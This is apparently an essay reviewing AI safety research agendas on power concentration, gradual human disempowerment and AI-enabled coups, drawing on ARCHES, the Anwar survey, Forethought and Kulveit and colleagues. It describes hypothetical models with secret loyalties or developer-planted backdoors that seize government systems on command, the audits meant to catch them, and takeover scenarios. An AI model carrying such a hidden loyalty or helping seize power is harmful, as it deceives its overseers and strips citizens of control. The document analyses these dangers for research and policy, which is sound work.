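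Critch and Russell concluded that regulators will need to test algorithms as they now test food and drugs, and that some institution must monitor how algorithms interact worldwide. That institution should assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. They also called for a new technical discipline to analyse the social setting algorithms operate in, perhaps starting from the diagrams software engineers use to document large systems.

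In a section on war, they returned to shared control and argued that a plan can look good to every party and still treat one of them badly over time. Suppose Alice and Bob share an AI system and disagree about whether a new policy will work. Alice thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of working, and Bob thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. They could split control equally, or they could bet on the outcome, with Alice taking full control if the policy works and Bob taking it if the policy fails. Each expects an 80 per cent chance of winning, so both prefer the bet to an equal split, and their voluntary agreement concentrates power in whoever wins.

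They also outlined a project for a doctoral student. Bob plays a video game without knowing its goal. Alice knows the goal but has no controller. She can either write to Bob herself and take a penalty, or send him a message drafted by an AI mediator without one. The student would train the mediator to draft messages Alice finds worth sending, then move on to versions where Alice and Bob have different goals.

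### The 2023 overview and the 2021 list

In 2023 Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 list, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with Mazeika and Woodside for general readers. They divided the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and placed power concentration under malicious use. They warned that someone could use censorship and mass surveillance to make that concentration irreversible. They counted a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so their overview includes the dictatorship that ARCHES left out.

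The 2023 overview places loss of control through delegation under the AI race, which it classes as an environmental or structural cause. It predicts that competition will push companies to automate human labour, which could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. The 2021 list treated excessive trust in models as a misjudgement that better calibration could correct, whereas the overview describes people ceding control under competitive pressure even though doing so is in nobody's interest.

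The proposed remedies also changed. To counter the race, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. To counter malicious use, they suggested better biosecurity, legal liability for developers and restricted access to the most dangerous models. Restricting access could keep a model away from terrorists, but fewer people would be able to use it, so the effect on power concentration would depend on who still had access.

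In their summary, they mention research directions only for rogue AIs, whose problems they describe as more technical than the others. The examples include AI systems that seek power, which the 2021 list had already covered. They had broadened the range of risks they described much more than the research they recommended.

### The same people wrote both kinds of paper

David Krueger co-wrote ARCHES and the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues. Hendrycks led the 2021 list and the 2023 overview. Russell co-wrote TASRA and the 2015 article on research priorities.

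The links extend beyond shared authorship. Hendrycks and colleagues thanked Mantas Mazeika, later a co-author of the overview, for comments on the 2021 list. Hendrycks, Critch and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* with four others, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites it. Steinhardt also worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists. Critch thanked Paul Christiano, another author of the 2016 list, for at least three hours of continuous conversation about existential risk from AI.

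Krueger had written about lost trade leverage four years before the 2024 survey, and the 2021 list cites ARCHES, so ignorance of structural risks cannot fully explain the gaps in either list. It could still explain the gaps in 2016, since ARCHES is weak evidence of what anyone knew then. Similarly, the 2023 overview can't show what Hendrycks thought in 2021. A person may also know an argument without accepting it, and one author does not decide what goes into a paper with many.

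Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was in the writing group for the second *International AI Safety Report*, a document for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report's chapter on systemic risks still has no main heading for power concentration or gradual disempowerment. Its two main headings are on labour markets and human autonomy. Yoshua Bengio explained in his foreword that the team had narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities after extensive consultation.

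### Whether the two kinds of paper have different jobs

One innocent explanation for the division is that a problem list has to give researchers something to work on, while a risk overview can include dangers that nobody yet knows how to study. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that they had written their overview for a wide audience, with stories and a simplified style, whereas most of their writing was for researchers who run experiments. On this view, Hendrycks was consistent when he warned the public about power concentration and gave machine learning researchers problems in robustness and monitoring.

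This explanation fits Hendrycks's two papers well but Critch's less well. *ARCHES* and *TASRA* describe the same kinds of danger and derive technical work from them, so the subject alone did not prevent anyone from posing research problems.

A defender of narrow lists could answer that much of that work was immature. Critch and Krueger did not rank their research directions, and they identified problems but no concrete starting research for the case of one person trying to control many AI systems. A list limited to problems ready for experiments could reasonably have left out human-compatible equilibria, which depend on a program that predicts a human being. Shared control is harder to exclude for that reason, because secure multi-party computation was already an established field in 2020.

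## 2024: how far the survey corrects the gap

In their 2024 survey, Anwar and colleagues criticized the 2016 and 2021 lists, and ARCHES, for not discussing the new problems that large language models raise. They did not set out to correct how earlier lists had treated structural risk, but they went further than the 2016 and 2021 lists in telling machine learning researchers that technical solutions would not be enough.

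### The case against a narrow list

Anwar and colleagues reversed the emphasis of the 2021 list, which had turned from social questions to technical ones. They wrote that the sociotechnical challenges in their survey, which concern language models together with the people and institutions that build and use them, would persist even if researchers solved every technical one. They called too narrow a technical focus "itself a critical challenge" to responsible development, because it can produce unrealistic or irrelevant solutions and, in the worst case, significant harm.

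The 2024 survey gives sociotechnical problems their own category so that researchers don't overlook them as "messy or out-of-scope". A problem belongs there if it mainly needs expertise from outside AI and if researchers have to study language models as part of the economy, politics and the rest of society. A question about citizens' influence over their government meets both conditions, but it would have fitted badly in the 2016 list.

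The survey also allows for different methods. Technical safety research usually relies on benchmarks, which are standard tests that a computer can score. Anwar and colleagues wrote that sociotechnical research may use benchmark scores, but only as part of a larger picture that draws on fields such as law and anthropology. Human leverage has no benchmark, and a good one is hard to imagine, so allowing other methods removes one reason for leaving it out.

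The 2024 survey gave corporate power and competition between developers each their own heading and research questions, the highest of the three levels of treatment. The 2021 list had only mentioned competition. Anwar and colleagues also linked competition to technical work by asking which trade-offs between safety and performance give developers strong incentives to sacrifice safety.

### A model loyal to its developer

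The survey's definitions, which tie alignment to the developer's intent and safety to unplanned harm, leave less room for power grabs.

Suppose the founder of an AI company wants to rule his country. He completely controls the company and trains a model to serve him personally. Ministries, police forces and banks buy the model, and it does their ordinary work well. When the founder tells it to, it locks ministers out of their systems and obeys him instead.

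The founder's model is aligned, because he intended it to obey him and it does. A footnote in the survey distinguishes a system that aims at whatever its developer wants, and so follows him when he changes his plans, from one that aims at particular things he happens to want. Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of alignment, meant the first. Anwar and colleagues were ambivalent, but the founder's model can count as aligned in either sense.

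The takeover falls outside their definition of safety, which does not cover intentional harm. The definition would still cover accidents during the takeover, for example if the model also shut down a hospital that the founder had meant to leave running.

Anwar and colleagues use a third term, assurance, for any evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as tests of its behaviour or explanations of its internal processing. An auditor could provide assurance of the model's alignment by showing that it always tries to do what the founder intends. The audit might then reassure a minister who didn't ask whose intentions the model follows.

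If an employee instead secretly trains the model to obey her, against the wishes of everyone else at the company, the model works against its developer's intent. It is therefore misaligned, and alignment research covers the case, though the country could suffer the same coup either way. If the founder shares control with a board that knows nothing of his plan, it is unclear under the definition whether the model is misaligned, because the definition assumes that the developer has a single intention.

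Anwar and colleagues do not always keep to these definitions. In the sociotechnical chapter, they drop the assumption about the developer's intent and ask whose values a model should have. They warn that a small group of developers could force its values on society. They also devote a challenge to malicious use, although their definition of safety excludes intentional harm. The definitions alone therefore did not keep power grabs out of the survey.

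These later passages still do not consider a developer who plans to seize power. One piece of evidence about imposed values is that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, gave answers on issues such as gun control that were closer to dominant US values than to those of other countries. Developers often choose a model's values implicitly, as Anwar and colleagues note, but the founder acts deliberately. The paper's suggested defences against malicious use include training models to refuse requests for phishing emails and embedding a detectable pattern in a model's output. Both depend largely on the developer's cooperation, so the founder could leave them out or exempt himself.

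Research on some questions under other headings would help against the founder. Anwar and colleagues ask how to detect backdoors in trained models, how to verify which development practices a company followed, and how to check that a company trained a model only on the data it declared. An inspector who could do these things might discover the founder's extra training. The question about data appears in a passage on the rights of writers and the workers who produce training data, so a reader worried about coups would have to notice that it is also relevant to them.

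### What counts as speculative

Anwar and colleagues state their inclusion criterion twice, in different words. In the introduction, they explain "unambiguous" as "not speculative". In the limitations section, they say they focused on challenges that are "imminent, and relatively undisputed" and therefore did not cover speculative ones.

A danger is speculative if there is little evidence for it, disputed if people disagree about it, and imminent if it will arrive soon. Competitive pressure is fairly clearly an imminent danger, and neither speculative nor disputed, since firms in other industries have already cut safety work to keep up with rivals. A coup that relied on AI soldiers and officials was not imminent in 2024, because the language models of the time could not have replaced an army or a civil service. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because its later stages are remote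 and disputed, but it would begin with ordinary automation, which the survey covers at length.

The survey also contains a good deal of speculation. Anwar and colleagues discuss a future in which language models and robots can do virtually all work, so that wages fall to the cost of using the machines. They also say the market for leading language models could, in the extreme case, become the entire economy. An AI-enabled coup is hardly more speculative than these scenarios. They also ask whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress, and cite sharp disagreement on the question.

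Biological and chemical weapons have their own heading, although no study of whether language models add to the risk had been conclusive. Some studies had suggested that the models could help people with little background make progress towards dangerous pathogens, while more recent ones had found existing models no more helpful than an internet search. Anwar and colleagues pointed out that the studies had used small samples and suggested moving them into real laboratories. They wanted researchers to describe explicitly how an attack might proceed and to set thresholds for action in advance. They also suggested working with people who study terrorism to learn what currently limits the number and severity of attacks.

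The same approach would work for coups. Researchers could ask political scientists what makes coups fail, then test whether AI systems could do the work of the people who stand in the way. As with pathogens, they could study this question while the danger is still uncertain, so uncertainty is a weak reason to leave out AI-enabled coups. A better reason is that the models of 2024 were far from making such coups possible.

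Anwar and colleagues refer readers to ARCHES and to the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues for speculative challenges. Those two works contain only some of the research on power grabs, mainly the proposals for shared control in ARCHES.

Anwar and colleagues also describe these two works and TASRA as discussing the large-scale harm a capable but misaligned AI system could do if people let it act unsafely. But TASRA and the overview also cover deliberate misuse of AI, in which the system may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

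### Limits that the authors admit

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that 13 of their 18 challenges are fully technical. Seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, and six the methods for developing and deploying them. The five sociotechnical challenges contain 83 of the 214 numbered research questions, so the survey is less lopsided when measured by questions than by challenges.

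Anwar and colleagues describe their treatment of sociotechnical challenges as narrow. They kept to challenges directly relevant to language models and favoured aspects that research could address. This is reasonable in a list of research problems, but it suits this subject less well, because some protections against a power grab, such as independent courts, depend more on political support than on research. Anwar and colleagues also say their discussion of governance leans towards the US, Europe and China. A country elsewhere might buy its AI systems from abroad, and its courts might then have no authority over someone like the founder.

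Anwar and colleagues also chose to put sociotechnical challenges in a separate chapter. They wanted a modular document that a wide audience could navigate, and they told readers the challenges could be read in any order. They admit that this oversimplifies the connections between technical and social problems, and that they could instead have discussed the social issues throughout the survey.

The survey discusses backdoors and corporate power in separate chapters. In the section on backdoors, the typical attacker is an outsider who tampers with training data. Anwar and colleagues note that someone with full access to a model could also insert a backdoor by hand, which may be much harder to remove with standard defences, though nobody had yet demonstrated this on a large language model. The company that built the model has that access. The passage on corporate power covers lobbying, public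 opinion and the funding of academic research. Neither passage raises the possibility that a company might put a backdoor in its own model, so a student who read only the section on backdoors would have little reason to think of it.

### What the survey leaves out

The sociotechnical chapter does not describe anyone using AI to take over a state. The closest passage is about surveillance and censorship by governments with dictatorial tendencies, which already hold power and which language models would help to read more of what people write and say. Anwar and colleagues also ask how rules on the use of AI could deter misuse by governments. That question could apply to the president with the obedient army, but they don't mention AI replacing the soldiers and officials whose refusal might have stopped him.

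The chapter also does not explain how changes in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another, although it contains several parts of such an explanation. Anwar and colleagues write that a few companies may come to dominate the market for language models, which could make governance harder, and that strong antitrust policy could limit this concentration. Together, these points imply a loop in which concentrated companies weaken the government's ability to restrain them and then become more concentrated. Anwar and colleagues warn elsewhere that companies can shift public opinion through the way their models answer questions, but they do not make the connection that this could reduce the demand for antitrust policy.

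The survey also covers only one step in the loss of human leverage. It discusses whether automation could reduce skilled workers' ability to resist immoral uses of technology, and warns that a narrowing group of powerful actors could gain from it. It does not address whether people who had lost this influence would also find it harder to protect their incomes or slow further automation.

Anwar and colleagues do not address whether people could regain influence over a state or an economy that no longer depended on them. In the sociotechnical chapter, they use the word irreversibility for the public release of a model's parameters, which a developer cannot take back. They mention "technological lock-in" once, alongside censorship, and suggest that people could evade both by hiding messages in a language model's output. They also ask how to account for changes in human values over time, which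 would matter if a model kept enforcing the values of the year its developer trained it.

Anwar and colleagues published the survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2024, after peer review. The published version has all of these omissions.

### Other lists from 2023 and 2024

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of alignment research, sums up the field's aims in four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Interpretability means people can understand a system's inner reasoning. Controllability means the system's actions and decisions remain subject to human oversight and intervention. Ethicality means the system upholds human norms and values in its decisions and actions.

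The founder's model does worse by these standards than by those of Anwar and colleagues. Helping one man take over a country violates human norms on almost any account of them, so the model fails on ethicality. It could still pass on controllability, because the founder is human and can oversee it, and the principle as worded does not specify which humans should have control. Interpretability would help outsiders discover the loyalty only if the founder let them inspect the model.

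All four principles in *AI Alignment* describe properties of an AI system. The honest government in the earlier example could therefore buy systems that met all four, and its citizens would still lose their leverage.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a list drawn up for AI2050, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's five-year, $125 million funding programme. The programme asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, then to say which problems people must have solved. The ten answers include, as separate problems, economic disruption, everyone's participation, socially responsible deployment, geopolitical disruption and sound governance. Under this test, a danger can go on the list even if nobody has shown that it comes from a fault in a machine.

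Researchers can agree on a broad heading more easily than they can study it. Leech and colleagues considered whether their subjects were "wicked problems", which may have no solution, and concluded that there was hope for partial solutions to more precisely stated versions. "Economic disruptions", for instance, becomes a question about human leverage only if someone frames it that way. They also warned that a few well-funded organisations could dominate AI, because training a model is expensive while each use of it is cheap. Their concern there was that newcomers would be shut out of research and markets. Although the paper appeared in 2024, it covers literature only up to January 2023.

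*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), is the list most useful against the founder. It collects technical problems whose solution would help people govern AI, and arranges them in a grid of six capacities by four targets. The capacities include assessing systems, gaining access to them and verifying claims about them. The targets are data, computing power, models and deployment. At least five people, including Yoshua Bengio, worked on both this paper and the survey by Anwar and colleagues.

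Reuel and colleagues assume that others may need to check a developer's claims. Their open problems include verifying a model's training data and properties, and making audits verifiable. Progress on these could let a ministry discover the founder's plan before it bought his model. They also list "shared model governance", which resembles the proposal in ARCHES to divide a system's components among several parties.

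Reuel and colleagues exclude government and public-sector uses of AI, so their list does not cover the president with the obedient army. They also note that earlier overviews, such as a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, had concentrated on labour displacement, inequality, shifts in national power and AI races. They treat these subjects as reasons for technical work. For example, a race in which developers sacrifice safety could create a need for new security mechanisms. Competitive pressure is therefore a reason to build tools, much as it was in the 2021 list, but these tools are meant to help enforce rules on developers.

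Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether the governance proposals behind their problems are desirable, and they warn that people could misuse some of the tools. Monitoring built into computer chips could reveal who is privately training the largest models, but it could also be used to spy on legitimate users. The risk is greater if the government is the danger. Their list includes verifying where chips are and using hardware to enforce limits on computing power. A president who had cancelled an election could use both to find and restrict his opponents' computers.

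## 2025: detailed accounts of gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

Two groups of researchers described structural risks in detail in the first four months of 2025. Kulveit and colleagues released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January, and a version appeared later that year as a position paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to take over a state.

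Both accounts start from the idea that rulers and companies depend on other people, and predict that AI could end this dependence. Forethought worries that one person or a small group could then hold power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think everyone could lose it, including the owners of the AI systems.

### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, and ask what keeps them doing so. People have explicit influence when they deliberately try to change an institution, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have implicit influence because institutions depend on them. For example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she pays for it, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay because she does useful work of her own.

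The argument then proceeds as follows:

1. Institutions replace people with AI systems that work better or more cheaply.
2. They come to need people less, which reduces implicit influence. Explicit influence falls too, because a strike does little harm to a company that can replace the strikers.
3. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI systems supply them more effectively than people did.
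4. An institution that has stopped serving people makes it harder to keep the others in line.
5. People eventually cannot command resources or affect decisions, and may struggle even to stay alive.

No step requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power. The first two steps extend familiar features of the labour market, but the last two are much more speculative.

### The economy and culture

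In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person decides which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over such decisions as well. Workers would then no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

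*Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons besides competition between firms why AI may replace human workers. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, and few similar rules apply to AI. Expectations can also speed up the change, because a student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has less reason to become an accountant. Firms then find fewer accountants to hire and turn to AI sooner.

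In a simplified model inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. Rising wages therefore would not show that workers were safe. The model illustrates a possible path but does not estimate how likely it is.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, perhaps because the government redistributes income, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

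"Gradual Disempowerment" describes culture as a competition between ideas, customs and stories, which until now have needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems can write, spread and select cultural material, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms.

Their early example is Sydney, a hostile and emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and the example is partly about people, who made Sydney famous because they found it fascinating.

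### A state that no longer depends on wages

Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of the state covers taxation and the law as well as the security forces. Governments have paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations of investment in education and the rule of law. If AI does most of the work, a government has less reason to invest this way.

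The law could also become harder for people to use. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Elections would continue, but voters and politicians might not understand the state's actions well enough to change them.

A hypothetical example shows how citizens could lose their leverage as taxpayers. Before automation, ten million people each earn $40,000 and pay a quarter of it in tax. Afterwards, one million people still work, at the same pay and tax rate, and the state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies.

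| Invented figures, per year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on AI and other capital | $20 billion | $290 billion |
| Total revenue | $120 billion | $300 billion |
| Wage taxes lost if half of all workers strike for a year | $50 billion (42% of revenue) | $5 billion (under 2% of revenue) |

The richer state can pay each of its 15 million adults $10,000 a year, or $150 billion in total. That leaves $150 billion for everything else, more than its entire revenue before automation. Most citizens might welcome the change.

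Their bargaining position is much worse, however. Before automation, a government that impoverished its workers also reduced its own income. Afterwards, it can halve the payments, save $75 billion and lose almost no revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would have lost their economic leverage over the state, while the state would have gained leverage over them.

The example covers only one mechanism, and citizens who can still vote could remove a government that cut their payments. The main historical evidence for the mechanism comes from states that depend on oil revenue, and it is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue. The AI companies in the example would also gain leverage, because they could threaten to withhold or move the income the government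 depends on. That leverage would concentrate power in the companies' owners rather than take it from everyone.

### How losses spread

States regulate companies and public opinion influences states, so institutions can keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco anyway, which shows that these checks can recover, though slowly.

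A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. The payments in the invented example make up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer relies on them. A government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would have more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help counter that control, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to public opinion that AI had already distorted.

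Kulveit and colleagues also expect the economy, culture and the state to weaken at the same time and for similar reasons, which might leave no healthy institution to repair the others. Their examples show that checks between institutions can fail, but not how often this would happen.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. For the long run, they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep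 a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values.

### Three ways AI could make coups easier

Forethought considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as political strategy and weapons development. No such systems existed in 2025, but Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It also noted that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well.

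The first danger is that AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader, as with the obedient army. Forethought explains how a democracy might acquire such an army. Tension with a rival country creates pressure to deploy military robots quickly, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody specifies which should prevail if they conflict. The flaw could go unnoticed until he gives an illegal order. He would not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces stayed out.

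AI systems could also have secret loyalties, like the model that ministries bought without knowing it would obey its founder.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. Access could also narrow within each company, because developers have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities from the public and even from most employees. A chief executive or senior official might be able to demand access anyway.

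Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous abilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors and different branches of government, and having more than one of them monitor how the abilities are used. This refines the advice in the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which was to restrict access to the most dangerous models.

The risk of a coup does not depend on whether developers solve alignment. If they wrongly believe they have solved it, someone might still seize power and later lose it to their own AI systems.

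### Rules and audits

Forethought wants model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that guide its training, to require systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. It also says that governments should not use AI for partisan purposes and that no single official should command enough military AI for a coup. Large groups of autonomous weapons could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Critch and Krueger proposed similar shared control in ARCHES, but Forethought's purpose is to prevent a coup.

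Training an AI system to refuse to help with a coup is difficult because parts of a coup can look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and a security team must find weaknesses in software before it can repair them. A single conversation may not look suspicious, so Forethought recommends that companies keep records and review how people use AI over time.

It proposes alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, as a defence against secret loyalties. A model might follow its specification in every test and still have a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to be able to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code. It also calls for more research on detection, building on work by Marks and colleagues (2025), and wants researchers to share their results with auditors.

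Forethought prefers independent auditors, to reduce conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that an internal team could examine everything while outsiders do a more limited audit. This arrangement is weak if the suspect is the chief executive, because the people with the best evidence would work for him.

An ambitious leader might remove these protections. Forethought replies that removing some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, would require another party's consent. It also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable protections could prevent some attempts. Leaders also have a reason to agree on protections while they do not know who will be able to stage a coup. That reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead, which supports Forethought's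 advice to begin early.

Some of Forethought's advice conflicts with other safety goals. It advises against merging the leading AI projects into one unless other dangers make it necessary, because outsiders might lack the expertise to audit the merged project, and the government and army would depend on a single supplier. But a merger could also reduce competitive pressure and leave more time for safety work.

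### Would the people who control AI lose power too?

Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, responded to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He agreed that ordinary citizens could lose their influence once nobody needed their work. But he asked why company executives and heads of state would lose theirs if they had solved alignment.

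Davidson argued on economic grounds that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the AI systems. He concluded that wealth would become highly concentrated but that people would still own it.

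He made a similar argument about political power. A few dozen people might control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful advisers with superhuman abilities would warn them of a coming catastrophe, and the group would be small enough to agree on how to avoid it. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment were about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He did not derive this number from a model, so it mainly shows how strongly he held the view.

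One of the paper's authors answered that ownership depends on a state that enforces property rights. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does now. Another participant said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but if nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension.

The same author doubted that formal power would remain real power. In Britain, HM Revenue & Customs still collects taxes in the monarch's name. Medieval monarchs had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, but the monarch today has almost no say. People might similarly remain the nominal owners of companies that AI systems ran as they pleased. A commenter objected that British monarchs did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, which looks more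 like a violent AI takeover than a gradual process. The objection weakens the example as evidence of a smooth transition, but the example still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

They also disagreed about who controls large institutions. The author argued that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, politicians might be left to approve decisions they had not made. Davidson asked why officials would not notice this and change the systems' goals. If the systems instead served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, and here the two accounts describe almost the same danger.

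Davidson expected people with money to keep control of culture because AI systems would have to produce what those people wanted. The author replied that culture shapes what people want, and claimed that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money had influenced Elon Musk. Davidson pointed out that AI systems producing culture would still have human owners, who could direct them. Another participant expected many of those owners to pay for clickbait.

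Another author suggested that leaders might give up power knowingly. Someone might accept a century of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. People who refused would fall behind in the meantime, which would pressure them to accept too. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might disagree about how to divide the benefits.

Part of the dispute comes from different meanings of "alignment". The first author used it for an AI system that does roughly what its developer wants, and held that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems were aligned in this sense. If alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, the author agreed that Davidson was right. The narrower meaning is close to the one Anwar and colleagues adopted in their 2024 survey, so the alignment research the survey describes could succeed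 without preventing gradual disempowerment. Definitions don't explain the whole dispute, because even under the narrower one, Davidson was still much more worried about AI systems that seek power.

He became more sympathetic when he tried to make the best case for the paper. In his version, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop offering truthful ones, and competition rewards those who hand over the most control. He found this coherent but still thought changes on that scale were unlikely. He also accepted that ordinary competition could concentrate power in a small elite without anyone setting out to seize it, a process that differs from a coup but has a similar result.

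Davidson thought this work could wait, because people would understand a gradual process better once it had started and could use AI to respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage people's means of responding, such as free public debate and responsive government. Waiting is reasonable only if those means still work when the danger becomes obvious.

### An AI representative for every citizen

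Davidson suggested in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that many oversight problems could disappear if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. Participants in other forum discussions made the stronger claim that an AI system acting as an extension of its user would keep that user in control. Kulveit and colleagues had listed AI delegates for citizens among their possible remedies, so the dispute is about whether delegates would be enough.

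In one of those discussions, one of the paper's authors replied that loyal representatives might not solve problems people share. Suppose several neighbouring states are in an arms race and each has a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to be the first to commit to threats. The author was unsure which was more likely, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

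In the invented example, a citizen's representative could explain the proposed cut to her payments, find other people who opposed it and help them vote against the government. But it could not make the government depend on her taxes again. Representatives would therefore help most where elections still decided who governed.

Davidson also suggested a way to reduce dependence on annual payments. The state could use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At an assumed return of 5 per cent, an income of $10,000 would require $200,000 per person. For the 15 million adults in the example, the total would be $3 trillion, or ten years of the state's revenue after automation. Citizens would then own the source of their income, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

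### Resistance and conflict

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out reactions that might slow or reverse it.

Jedlička's historical examples included the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. He also pointed to recent action against AI, such as union campaigns for protective rules in the creative industries. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. He imagined a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of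 it.

These examples make a passive public seem unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Writers can strike effectively while studios still need them, so resistance is most likely to work before people have lost much of their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues did consider unrest, and they thought an automated security force might predict it and stop it early. They also discussed checks between institutions at length, so their paper is less one-sided than Jedlička suggests.

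Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. He expects countries to diverge because the European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and social security, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which limit AI would fall behind, so that the strongest economies would be those where citizens had lost the most influence. Whether national differences protect people therefore depends partly on how much a country would lose by limiting AI.

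Jedlička's own concept, social singularity, is an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. For example, fear of being replaced might lead a country to restrict AI before AI could replace most workers. In the same way, a warning about gradual disempowerment could help prevent it. This is compatible with the paper he criticises, whose authors wrote that people could still intervene. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment might progress gradually for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. If he is right, the outcome is harder to predict, but disempowerment remains possible.

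### What the older lists offer against these dangers

The table matches the dangers described in 2025 with the closest research problems or discussions in earlier papers.

| Danger | Closest earlier work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Backdoor detection, in the 2021 and 2024 lists | Audits in which the company's own leaders are suspects |
| Open loyalty to one leader | Shared control of an AI system, in ARCHES | Whose orders should prevail in a constitutional crisis |
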